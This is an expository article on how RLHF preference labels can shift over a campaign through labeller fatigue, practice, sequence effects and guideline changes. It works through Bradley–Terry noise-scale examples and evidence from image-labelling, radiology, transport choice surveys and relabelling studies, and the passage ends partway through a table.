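# Annotator drift, fatigue and guideline change in RLHF preference collection

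## What does a preference-collection campaign assume about its labellers?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models on people's judgements of their answers. A developer hires labellers, usually contractors, to read two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The method uses these comparisons because most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. The developer uses the preference labels to train a second network, the reward model, to score any answer. The developer then trains the language model itself (called the policy in reinforcement learning) to produce answers that score highly.

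A preference-collection campaign takes weeks or months. Over that time labellers get tired, gain experience, receive new instructions and see better answers, and any of these might change which answer they pick. Standard training ignores when labels were collected and treats them all as draws from one unchanging source, an assumption known as stationarity. Some violations of this assumption are harmless and others are not, depending on the mechanism involved.

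### One comparison, from prompt to policy

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach. A model trained only to imitate human-written summaries mentioned a date with a girl he had met a few days earlier and his question about what to bring. A model trained with RLHF also mentioned that this was his first date, that they would cycle, and that he was nervous.

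In the summarization project, labellers first read each summary without the post and wrote down what it seemed to mean. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale to show how confident they were that one was better. The instructions listed six qualities, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, and gave more weight to those near the top. They gave no firm rule for trading one quality against another. The researchers expected labellers to develop that part of their judgement on the job, "through practice and feedback".

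The reward model takes in the post and one summary and outputs a single score. Training uses only which summary the labeller chose, and adjusts the network so that the chosen summary's score rises relative to the other's. After tens of thousands of such comparisons, the researchers let the policy write new summaries, score each with the reward model, and make high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The labeller's judgement about the beach date affects the policy only through this process, which doesn't retain who made the judgement or when.

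In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to general requests with about 40 contractors. Their labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

### Why the labels come in batches

A reward model is reliable only near the kinds of answers in its training data, and an improving policy soon produces answers unlike them. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that their reward models became less trustworthy at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of data there. They therefore had labellers compare answers from the best current policy, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They repeated this roughly weekly for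 about five weeks. This last phase added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons to some 96,000 collected with earlier models.

Commercial campaigns follow a similar schedule. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes a typical contract as six weekly batches. The first weeks are mainly for calibration, and the team hopes to improve its model in the later ones. Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages of collection. Lambert stresses that the answers should come from the current family of models, since different models write differently.

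As a result, the date of a comparison is correlated with the quality of the answers being compared, and old and new labels are pooled. Stiennon and colleagues trained every reward model on all the labels they had so far, and Bai and colleagues gave every comparison equal weight. Bai and colleagues also warn that they did not hold their group of workers fixed, and they expected its quality to have improved as the project went on.

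### The model behind the reward model

Nearly all of this rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and two answers y and y′,

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score, and the prediction depends only on the difference between two scores. If the fuller beach summary scores 1.2 and the shorter one 0.2, the gap is 1 and the model predicts that labellers choose the fuller one 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

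Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Write w for the winner of each comparison and l for the loser. The log-likelihood is then

L(r) = Σ log σ(r(x,w) − r(x,l)), summed over all labels.

With a gap of 1, a label for the fuller summary adds log 0.73, or −0.31, to the sum, and a label against it adds log 0.27, or −1.31. If 100 people judged this pair and 73 chose the fuller summary, the sum would peak at a gap of log(73/27), or almost exactly 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is ordinary logistic regression on score differences, but that real labels also reflect fatigue, instructions and expertise.

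In practice a pair rarely gets 100 labels. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one per pair. The network therefore estimates the gap from similar pairs, which other people may have judged in other weeks, so its estimate always depends on stationarity.

The formula also hides a second quantity. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) derives the curve from a small story about choice: a labeller has a private value for each answer, a random disturbance shifts each value at the moment of judging, and the labeller picks whichever comes out higher. The size of the disturbance determines how sharply choices follow the scores. Writing that sharpness as β, the noise scale, gives

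P(y preferred to y′) = σ(β[r(x,y) − r(x,y′)]).

A lower β means more random choices. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, a chapter on comparing examination standards, includes such a parameter and notes that one can arbitrarily set it to 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) recovers the Bradley–Terry model from a more general one by fixing the scale at 1. Fixing β is harmless while the true value stays constant, because the reward model can rescale its scores to compensate. If β halves midway through a campaign, no single rescaling fits the choices made both before and after the change.

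The standard formula uses the same r and β for every labeller, date and version of the guidelines. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the assumption as one reward function behind every comparison, and lists disagreement between labellers among its violations. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) names the assumption of stationarity and contrasts it with a "dynamic" Bradley–Terry model whose score depends on time. It notes that under ordinary training, a real change in preferences looks like label noise. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* says that preferences "drift during and after labeling".

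### Judgement change and answer change

"Drift" covers two things that need separate names. One is judgement change, a change over time in how labellers would label the same pair. For example, most labellers might choose the shorter of two beach summaries in March, but most choose the fuller one when shown the same pair in May.

Answer change is a change in the answers labellers see, while the way they judge them stays the same. In March labellers might compare a clumsy summary with a decent one, and in May they might compare two good summaries from the same policy. Labels become harder to predict, but labellers who saw a March pair again would label it as before. The effect can be large. Stiennon and colleagues report that researchers on the summarisation project agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest kind of pair and about 65% on the hardest.

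Stationarity as defined here concerns only changes in labellers' judgement. The score r is a function of the answer, so new answers are just new inputs to it. The reward model may well score them badly, but that is a failure to generalise, and more data of the same kind would help. Changes in judgement are worse because there is then no single r to find.

Four causes are plausible in any long campaign:

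- Tiredness within a working session changes judgement, perhaps by making choices more random or by pushing people towards shortcuts.
- Experience over weeks also changes judgement, as labellers learn what to look for or settle into habits.
- Revised instructions are meant to change judgement. They can bring answer change along with them if the developer alters the prompts or models at the same moment.
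- Stronger answers are answer change by definition, but they may also alter what labellers expect. Bai and colleagues found that gaps between some of their models looked smaller than in an earlier experiment. They put this mainly down to a change in how the models generated text, and mentioned as another possibility that workers had grown used to better answers.

Training on pooled labels fits roughly the average choice of whoever is working, so turnover can shift that average even if no individual labeller changes their mind.

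### Why a harsher labeller does no harm

The most familiar kind of drift in marking is in severity, where an examiner gets stricter while working through the pile. This drift does not affect paired comparisons. Bramley gives the argument, which goes back to the psychometrician David Andrich. Let S be the quality of a piece of work, F the judge's severity and e a random error. The judge's impression of A is S_A − F + e_A, and of B it is S_B − F + e_B. The choice depends on the difference between them, S_A − S_B + e_A − e_B, in which F cancels out.

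*Rank ordering and paired comparisons* (Bramley and Oates, 2010) gives the example of a severe judge who would give two pieces of work a B and a lenient judge who would give both an A. The two judges can still agree on which piece is better, because differences in severity cancel out in a comparison. A constant added to every reward model score cancels out in the same way. Ouyang and colleagues observe that it leaves the training loss unchanged, and they choose its value after training for convenience.

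Ratings are vulnerable to changes in a labeller's strictness. Ouyang and colleagues also asked labellers to rate overall quality from 1 to 7. If a labeller becomes one point stricter between the first week and the eighth, an answer that would have earned a 6 earns a 5, and a developer comparing the averages will think the model has got worse. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that even one person's use of a rating scale can vary substantially when they repeat an experiment on another day.

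The cancellation needs an equal shift in both scores, though. A labeller who turns harsh on long answers only has changed the weight they give to length. Suppose the score is completeness plus brevity, and the fuller beach summary leads by 2 on completeness and trails by 1 on brevity, which gives the gap of 1 from before. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives these chances:

| Change in the labeller | Effective gap | Chance of choosing the fuller summary |
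|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 73% |
| Both scores fall by 2 | 1 | 73% |
| Completeness counts half as much, brevity half as much again | −0.5 | 38% |
| The noise scale halves | 0.5 | 62% |
| Whatever is on the left gains 0.5 | 1.5 on the left, 0.5 on the right | 82% or 62% |

A change of weights is the dangerous case because it reverses the majority and trains the reward model on a different standard of quality. A lower noise scale preserves the order of the answers but shrinks the differences between them. A preference for the left-hand answer mostly averages out if software assigns sides at random (the mean of 82% and 62% is 72%), but it biases the results if the newer model always appears on the same side.

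Something like severity can still affect the dataset when comparisons are filtered by preference strength. Bai and colleagues asked how strong each preference was and discarded comparisons at the weakest level. A labeller who grew more cautious about claiming a clear preference would then change which comparisons were kept, even if all their choices stayed the same.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually check labels by measuring how often they agree. Inter-annotator agreement compares different labellers on the same item, while intra-annotator agreement compares one labeller's answers at two different times. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) computes both, the second from a set of texts that each person labelled and later relabelled.

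The simplest measure is the percentage of matches. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% between their labellers. Since two people tossing coins would match half the time on a two-way choice, statisticians correct for chance. Cohen's kappa, in the form that James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out, is

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. With P_e at 50%, agreement of 72.6% becomes a kappa of 0.45.

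Kappa's correction for chance agreement depends on what counts as a label. Suppose two labellers agree on 85% of pairs. If the labels are "left" and "right" and sides are random, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70. If the same choices are labelled "new model" and "old model", and each labeller picks the new model 90% of the time, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa drops to 0.17. A campaign whose new models win increasingly often could therefore report a falling kappa even though its labellers judge exactly as before.

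Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. It divides the amount of disagreement in the labels, D_o, by the amount that chance alone would produce, D_e, and subtracts the result from 1, so α = 1 − D_o/D_e. James notes that it works with any number of labellers, allows missing labels, and can count a near miss on an ordered scale as less serious than a complete reversal. Allowing missing labels matters here because most items in a campaign have one label. In the summarisation project, only 10–20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool.

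Neither correction makes inter-annotator agreement a test of whether judgements have changed. If new instructions shift everyone's judgements in the same direction, labellers can still agree with one another even though they would no longer agree with their own earlier labels. Intra-annotator agreement can detect that change, and the pattern of mismatches can also be informative. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's function, in runs months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently, and the differences were systematic, with similar sequences of labels offset by one step. This was one person on an unusual task, but it shows that someone can be consistent in one part of a judgement and not in another.

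A labeller whose preferences never change will still sometimes disagree with their earlier answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a gap of 1 between the two responses' scores, two independent judgements of the same pair match only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). A repeat rate of 61% after two months is therefore no evidence of drift. To suggest drift, the rate has to be lower than the repeat rate after a short interval, which may itself be inflated because labellers remember their first answers.

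## Do judgements change within a working session?

A labeller who spends an afternoon comparing answers may tire, may get better at the job, and may let one comparison influence the next. Fatigue makes choices more random or pushes the labeller towards a default, such as the left-hand answer or "about the same". Practice makes choices faster and more consistent. A sequence effect, in which the item or label just before influences the current label, can stay the same size all afternoon.

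These effects leave different traces in the data, provided the developer records the order and time of every choice and the side on which each answer appeared. Number one labeller's comparisons t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let y be the answer on the left. Two extra terms in the Bradley–Terry formula then keep the effects apart:

P(left at t) = σ(β_t[r(x,y) − r(x,y′)] + b_t + γs_(t−1))

Here β_t is the noise scale at position t, and b_t is the pull towards the left-hand side. s_(t−1) is 1 if the labeller chose left last time and −1 if they chose right, and γ measures how much the previous choice matters.

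When the left-hand answer leads by 1, as before, halving β_t lowers the chance that the labeller chooses it from 73% to 62%, while a pull of 0.5 towards the left raises that chance from 73% to 82%. A developer who looked only at pairs with the better answer on the left would mistake the pull for an improvement in accuracy. With γ at −0.3, the labeller leans away from the side chosen last, choosing left 67% of the time after a left and 79% after a right.

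Practice has the opposite effect, raising β_t or shrinking b_t. Response times help interpret these changes. A labeller who speeds up has probably learned the task if β_t holds steady, but has probably stopped reading carefully if β_t falls.

The formula still assumes that r stays fixed, but a tired labeller who stops checking facts and judges by length instead has changed the weights behind r. So when a study finds that choices became less predictable, it matters a lot whether those weights changed too.

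This way of measuring fatigue only works if items come in random order. If a queue starts with clear pairs (a gap of 2) and ends with close ones (a gap of 0.5), a labeller who never tires would pick the better answer 88% of the time at the start and 62% at the end, which looks like fatigue. Random order removes the link between position and difficulty. It doesn't correct for people who leave early, so the safest comparison is between each labeller's late choices and their own early ones. The task also has to look the same throughout, because *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) found that the layout of the labelling screen can affect hate-speech labels.

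### Two hundred images in a row

The clearest public record of whole sessions is CIFAR-10H, an image-labelling dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers sorted small photographs into ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. Each worker labelled 200 images, with ten attention checks mixed in, and the raw files include the order of the answers and the response times. The correct categories are known, so anyone can track a worker's accuracy through the session.

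Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, compared each worker's first 100 images with their last 100. Average accuracy across the dataset was 94.9%. Only 18 workers (0.7%) became less accurate by more than ten percentage points, and nine of them had passed the dataset's attention checks. Other workers labelled the same images accurately, so a run of hard images can't explain the drops.

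Chance might explain a few of these drops. A worker whose underlying accuracy stays at 85% has about a one in fifty chance of dropping that much between two sets of 100 images, although at 95% the chance is below one in a thousand. The count also leaves out workers who improved by as much, so it doesn't show the average trend. It does suggest that large drops in accuracy are rare in a session of this length on a task this easy.

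Mou and colleagues then picked three of the 18 workers for their experiments because the workers' accuracy changed in structured ways. One was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply, and passed only six of the ten attention checks, below the dataset's threshold. Another fell to about 15% accuracy somewhere between the 100th and 120th images and then recovered completely. The third improved at the start, stayed near-perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered. Because these cases were hand-picked, they don't show how a typical worker behaves, but they do show that assuming a steady decline from fresh to tired would misdescribe some people badly.

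The paper uses these workers to test a method for sharing work between a classifier and a human. The standard version, known as learning to defer, passes an image to the human whenever the human is more likely than the classifier to be right, and it treats the human's reliability as constant. The new version also uses the position in the sequence and whether the human's recent answers were correct. In tests with simulated experts that followed the three workers' accuracy curves, the new version raised the joint accuracy of human and classifier by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the workers' real answers, but the smallest could no longer be distinguished from zero.

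Most of the benefit came from having learned each worker's curve in advance. When the researchers withheld all feedback on whether the worker was correct, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. A preference campaign would start without knowing its labellers' curves and would have no answer key to check their judgements against.

### Tiredness over a working day

An image-labelling session is short, so Mou and colleagues point to radiology for longer stretches. In a workshop study by Alshabibi and colleagues, 197 radiologists read mammograms, and their specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Vosshenrich and colleagues analysed 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists and measured how closely each draft matched the version that senior staff approved. The match got worse over the working day but partly recovered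 around midday, and this recovery was smaller towards the end of the week.

The midday recovery fits fatigue better than practice, since a lunch break wouldn't undo the effects of practice. But hospital cases don't arrive in random order, and if afternoon cases were harder on average, that could produce some of the same curve. Similarity between drafts is also only a rough measure of accuracy.

When Mou and colleagues rescaled the trainees' pattern to the accuracy range of individual radiologists, the swings in accuracy were too small to change which cases the system should hand to the human. They had to exaggerate the pattern to get a useful test of their method.

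### One label leans on the last

Sequence effects have firmer evidence in text labelling. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, reanalysed several datasets in which about ten or more workers had labelled the same items in the same order. They predicted each label from the worker's previous label, controlling for the experts' answer and, on tasks with two labels, for how often the worker used each one.

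On those two-label tasks, competent workers tended to alternate labels. One task was to say which of two events in a text happened first. Among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, the coefficient on the previous label was −0.57, which means that a worker who gives a label half the time after its opposite would repeat it only 36% of the time. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the coefficient was −0.17, which gives 46%. Neither effect was statistically significant when all workers were included. Mathur and colleagues suspect that workers who gave every item the same label masked the alternation.

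They offer two explanations. One is the gambler's fallacy, where a worker expects the two labels to balance out even over a short run, and so feels a "true" is overdue after several "false" labels. The other is contrast, where a strong item makes the next one look weak.

Ratings of machine translations showed the opposite effect. Workers scored sets of 100 sentences on a 100-point scale, and a high score tended to raise the next one. A score one standard deviation higher raised the next by only 0.03 standard deviations for good workers, but by 0.19 for workers whose scores failed quality control.

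Among good workers, the previous score's influence also weakened, from 0.044 in the first third of the set to 0.015 in the last third. Fatigue should, if anything, have strengthened it. The researchers think workers were still settling on how to use the scale during the early sentences, so the shrinking sequence effect would reflect practice. The effect did not shrink among rejected workers.

Averaging over more workers didn't remove the bias. With one rating per sentence, translations that followed a good translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a poor one. With 15 ratings per sentence, the difference was still 0.12, because all 15 workers saw the sentences in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, so that the order effects are independent between workers and averaging can reduce them.

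Paired comparisons should be less exposed to this. If an excellent answer makes a labeller harsher on both answers in the next pair, the effect cancels out. A habit of alternating between left and right doesn't cancel, but when sides are assigned at random it is unrelated to which answer is better, so it mostly adds noise.

### Thirteen choices between trains

Economists have tested for fatigue in paired choices for decades, using stated-choice experiments in which people choose between hypothetical options, such as a cheap slow train and a fast expensive one. The analysis uses the same logistic model as a reward model, except that the score is a weighted sum of listed features such as fare and journey time. Because the features are known numbers, a researcher can hold the weights constant across the questionnaire and estimate the noise scale separately at each position. Only the ratios between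 these noise scales can be measured, so one position must be the baseline.

Bradley and Daly (1994) did this in *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue* with 243 people in the Netherlands. Each person made about 13 choices between train services that differed in fare, journey time, number of changes and comfort. After an easy opening question, the software presented pairs in random order. The noise scale fell almost steadily. The last column of the table below applies the estimates to an option that leads by 1 at the baseline.

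| Position in the questionnaire | Noise scale | Chance of choosing the better option |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 (baseline) | 1.00 | 73% |
| 4–5 | 0.76 | 68% |
| 6–7 | 0.71 | 67% |
| 8–9 | 0.66 | 66% |
| 10–11 | 0.57 | 64% |
| 12–13 | 0.33 | 58% |
| 14 and later | 0.36 | 59% |

The trade-offs hardly changed. The model estimated that people would pay 11.60 guilders to save an hour when it ignored the decline, and 11.24 when it allowed for it. This suggests that fatigue makes people's choices noisier without changing their preferences, which would harm a reward model less than a change in the preferences themselves.

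That conclusion is a little uncertain. Bradley and Daly also fitted separate weights at every position and called the improvement insignificant. But their figures (a log-likelihood gain of 33 units for 45 extra parameters) give a p-value of about 0.02 under the standard likelihood-ratio test, so the weights may have changed somewhat.

The interview design could also make late choices look noisier even if nobody was tired. The software stopped once it could infer a person's complete ranking of the nine services, so only some people reached the fourteenth question. A pair still unresolved by then was more likely to be a close call for that person. Someone who hates changing trains, for instance, would have settled early the pairs where changes decided the choice. As a check, the researchers simulated answers with a constant noise scale, and the decline disappeared. But they used the pairs people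 had actually seen, so the check would miss an effect of how the software chose those pairs.

Their other case study is relevant to campaigns that collect rankings, such as that of Ouyang and colleagues, whose labellers ranked up to nine answers at once. About 300 Stockholm bus commuters ranked nine versions of a bus service by laying cards along a metre stick. The analysis treated each ranking as a chain of choices: the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. By the eighth choice, the noise scale had dropped to between a fifth and a quarter of its starting value. Once the model allowed for this drop, the weights also shifted, with clean buses mattering more relative to the other features.

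Fatigue may not be the cause, because people may care less about the order of options they dislike. The source of the noise makes little difference to a reward model. Pairs from the bottom of a ranking could be far less reliable than pairs from the top, even though the labeller produced them all in one sitting.

### The dispute over decision fatigue

The 1994 result became the standard argument for keeping questionnaires short, but Daly later helped to challenge it. *Not bored yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012) repeated the test on five transport surveys from Britain, Denmark, Australia and the United States, with about 7,200 respondents in total. Each person answered between 8 and 16 questions in random order. The noise scale went up and down but showed no general decline in any of the surveys. It rose in one of three samples from a study of toll roads in Atlanta, especially after the fourth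 question, which fits practice better than fatigue.

In the Danish survey, a bias towards the left-hand option looked like a change in noise. Among people who weren't commuting, the estimated noise scale dropped sharply between the first question and the second. So many of them had picked the left-hand option on the first question that journey time had no statistically significant influence on their answers to it. This bias, b_t in the formula, was large at t = 1 and then shrank quickly. Because the model held b_t constant, the shrinkage appeared as a change in β_t. A labeller's first few comparisons may therefore be less reliable than the last few.

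Hess and colleagues also found that the weights themselves changed during several surveys. In a British study of rail travel, people became more sensitive to time, cost and safety over 15 questions, but by different amounts. The researchers suggest that respondents were discovering what they wanted as they answered. If so, practice changes r, and early and late labels reflect somewhat different standards.

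In a review of earlier work, Hess and colleagues list some studies that found no change, some that found only learning, and some that found learning followed by fatigue. Bateman and colleagues asked 16 questions and got the most reliable answers to the last one.

Whether answers get worse during a session may depend partly on how people take the survey. Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, asked one sample by post and another online to make repeated choices about high-speed internet service. The postal answers stayed consistent throughout, while the quality of the online answers declined. The online result is more relevant to labellers, who also work at a screen. However, the decline may partly reflect who agrees to take online surveys, and paid labellers whose quality is scored have more reason to stay careful.

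Published results may also disagree for a second reason, which is that studies model differences between people in different ways. Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014), in *Learning and Fatigue Effects Revisited*, show that the measured size of order effects depends on whether the model allows preferences and noise levels to vary between people. They consider this a significant reason for the disagreement.

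Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015), in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, asked people in Ireland about protecting rare fish in the Lough Melvin catchment and divided each person's run of choices into early, middle and late phases. Their model estimates what share of people follow each pattern of change across the phases, rather than fitting one trend to everyone. About two-thirds kept the same preferences and the same level of noise in their choices throughout. Among the rest, the most common pattern was learning early on and fatigue towards the end.

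An average can obscure a mixture like this. Suppose two-thirds of labellers stay at a noise scale of 1, a sixth improve to 1.5 and a sixth tire to 0.5. The average is still 1, so a plot of the average alone would be flat. Campbell and colleagues report that allowing for learning and fatigue changed their estimates of what people would pay, whereas Hess and colleagues found that adjusting the noise scale made almost no difference to theirs. The two results are compatible if changes in the weights are what matter, because only Campbell's model included those changes in its estimates of willingness to pay.

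### What carries over to RLHF

None of these experiments had people compare a language model's answers. The closest are the choice experiments, which use paired choices and the same logistic model, but their options fit on a few lines and most of the experiments stop within 20 questions. A labeller may spend hours reading pairs of long answers and checking the facts in both. This can be more tiring, and it makes shortcuts more tempting, because judging by length or confident tone saves much more effort on a long answer than on a few lines of text.

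The safest prediction from the existing evidence is a practice effect among people new to the task, since early responses were unsteady in translation ratings and in some of the travel surveys. Fatigue probably affects a minority of labellers in sessions as short as those in the experiments. How many it would affect over a full working day of comparisons is unknown.

A developer could test for changes within a session using ordinary campaign data, if the queue is in random order and the records include each comparison's position in the session and the side on which each answer appeared. If the noise scale fell from 1 to 0.8 over a session, labellers judging pairs with a gap of 1 would go from choosing the better answer 73% of the time to 69%. Detecting that drop at the 5% significance level with 80% power takes about 1,900 comparisons from the start of sessions and as many from the end. Bai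 and colleagues collected 22,000 comparisons in their last five weeks alone. To detect shortcuts as well, the developer would need to check whether answer length predicts labellers' choices better late in a session than early on.

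## Do the same people judge differently after weeks or months?

A night's sleep should undo most of the fatigue from a labelling session. The effects of experience last longer, and over several weeks labellers may change their standards without noticing. The direct test is to have labellers judge the same comparisons again weeks later and measure how often they agree with their earlier answers (intra-annotator agreement).

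Some labels will differ by chance, but the direction of the changes can help show whether a labeller's judgement has shifted. Suppose a labeller chooses between a long and a short answer for 200 pairs, then judges the same pairs again two months later and changes 60 choices, a repeat rate of 70%. If 30 choices move from long to short and 30 from short to long, random error could explain all of them. If 50 move from long to short and only 10 from short to long, the labeller has probably come to like long answers less.

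### Thirty texts, before and after

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, 25 people labelled AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. They looked for 20 techniques, such as flattery and "door-in-the-face" (making an outrageous request so that the real one seems modest). Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and 15 were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labelled 30 dialogues in one week and about 175 others over the next two weeks, then relabelled the first 30 from scratch.

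The average technique kept only 65% of its original labels in the second round, although the total number of technique labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816. If that rate held overall, annotators dropped about 640 labels and added about 630 new ones. Krippendorff's alpha between a person's two rounds averaged 0.442, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It was higher for the experts (0.514) than for the others (0.394).

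The total number of labels stayed steady because changes in the two groups nearly cancelled out. Experts found more techniques per dialogue the second time (2.29, up from 2.06), and the others found fewer (2.51, down from 2.68). This amounts to roughly 70 more labels from the experts and 75 fewer from the others.

Labels also moved between techniques. The labellers kept 75% of their "door-in-the-face" labels but only 41% of their "liking" labels (getting people to agree because they like you). The most common change was from "liking" to "labeling", which usually means telling someone they have a trait so that they live up to it. Overall, they used "labeling" 46% more often and "liking" 25% less often. Random errors would have moved about as many labels in each direction, so the labellers had probably changed how they distinguished the techniques.

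Preference labels could hide a change in the same way. Suppose a new model wins 60 out of 100 comparisons in March, and labellers judge the same 100 pairs again in May. This time they reject 20 of the model's winning answers as padded, and choose 20 of its losing answers because they are more accurate. The win rate is still 60%, so a developer who tracks only that number would miss the change and train the reward model on two different standards of quality.

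The researchers also tested whether the later labels were better. They gave one language model labelled dialogues as examples in its prompt and fine-tuned another on fewer than 150 dialogues. They then scored the overlap between each model's predicted techniques and the labellers' choices on other dialogues, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model and training | First-round labels | Second-round labels | Gain |
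|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 3 examples | 0.4523 | 0.4534 | 0.0011 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 10 examples | 0.4874 | 0.4962 | 0.0088 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 30 examples | 0.5214 | 0.5363 | 0.0149 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.2684 | 0.2753 | 0.0069 |

The gain with three examples is much smaller than the variation between runs. The other gains are modest. The differences became insignificant when the researchers accepted any technique that two of the five labellers marked, instead of requiring a majority.

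The test may also have favored the second-round labels. The same people produced the test labels in the two weeks between the rounds, just after a calibration session in which the researchers answered questions and cleared up technical misunderstandings. Because only the first-round labels predate that session, the second-round labels may have done better only because they shared a standard with the test. The session may also have contributed to the changes in the labels, alongside practice, although the researchers avoided using any of the texts as examples.

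By the second round, labellers worked faster (5.9 minutes per text, down from 6.6) and felt more certain of their answers, but rated the work as more demanding. In interviews, most said they had become more confident and that their ratings had moved from moderate towards the extremes. One found the later texts more ambiguous. Growing confidence would change which comparisons pass a filter on preference strength.

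### How often people repeat themselves

Few researchers measure whether the same people judge differently after weeks or months. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how well labellers agreed with themselves. Most of those that gave enough detail had labellers repeat items within the same session.

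They then ran their own test with 16 crowd workers, who labelled 50 items for each of four tasks and labelled them all again two weeks later. The workers gave the same label 74.2% of the time. The rate was lowest for judging sentiment (69.2%) and highest for deciding whether a phrase refers to something (80.5%). Every worker's rate fell between 67.5% and 81.5%, so a few careless people can't explain the result. Abercrombie and other colleagues had earlier found a rate of 74.5% for hate-speech labels over a similar interval.

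These rates probably understate how consistent people are on ordinary items, because the researchers chose items that had divided earlier labellers. The rates could also occur without any change in judgement. On a task with two labels, someone with a constant 85% chance of choosing one of them would repeat their earlier choice about 74% of the time.

Studies that vary the interval are more informative, and Abercrombie and colleagues found two. Li and colleagues (2010) had people match words in a sentence to words in its translation, then repeat the task after one week, two weeks or a month. Consistency fell steadily as the gap grew. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) found the same for ratings repeated after a few minutes to a few days. Fading memory may explain much of the decline over the first few days, but it is a weaker explanation for a decline between two weeks and a month, when most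 people would already have forgotten how they labelled a particular item.

The longest gaps between repeated judgments were in Shvets's study, where an expert on Sumerian myths repeated a segmentation and labelling task after five weeks to ten months. Cohen's kappa between the expert's earlier and later judgments was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for which categories they belonged to. The expert had invented the categories, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the low agreement.

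Abercrombie and colleagues suggest considering self-agreement together with agreement between people, because a change that everyone shares may lower only self-agreement. They expected this pattern to be rare and found it in 9% of their items, though with only 16 people, some of those cases could be due to chance. The scheme also failed a validation test. Experts sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, and these categories had no significant relationship with either kind of agreement.

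### A jump between batches

Choosing the better of two answers is partly a matter of taste, as is the task in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026). Two of the paper's authors, A1 and A2, read 1,000 sentences containing "rather than" from research papers and marked each use as annoying, legitimate or unsure, without knowing which paper it came from. They worked through two batches on different days, and in each batch 40 early sentences came back later under new identifiers.

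A1 kept 61 of 80 labels on these hidden repeats, and A2 kept 67. Most changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". A1 changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, while A2 changed two to "annoying" and none away. The repeats gave no sign that either person was becoming easier or harder to annoy.

The overall rates were less stable. Among sentences from 2026 papers, A2 marked 5.6% as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with no trend within either batch. A1 thought they were growing more annoyed as the work went on, but their rate was 11.5% in the first batch and 11.6% in the second, so people may be poor judges of their own drift.

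A2's jump was from about 14 of 252 sentences in one batch to 40 of 400 in the other, which is borderline significant (p is about 0.05). If the difference is real, gradual learning probably didn't cause it, because A2's rate should then also have risen within each batch. A2 may have been more easily annoyed on the second day. In a later set of sentences, A2's rate for 2026 papers was back down to 5.0%, while A1's had risen to 17.9%. That set also included sentences from papers written by GPT models, which may have affected how the annotators judged the others. Still, it seems more likely that the annotators' standards varied from one occasion to the next than that they shifted steadily.

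The hidden repeats could not detect A2's jump because both copies of each sentence were in the same batch. To detect a change between March and May, a developer has to repeat March items in May.

### Agreement that fell as the weeks passed

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement between annotators over a campaign of about two months. Three native Setswana-speaking students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets, mostly in seven batches of 500. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, measured by a version of kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance.

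The researchers' main finding concerns timing. They grouped the tweets by how much time passed between the first student's label and the last student's.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
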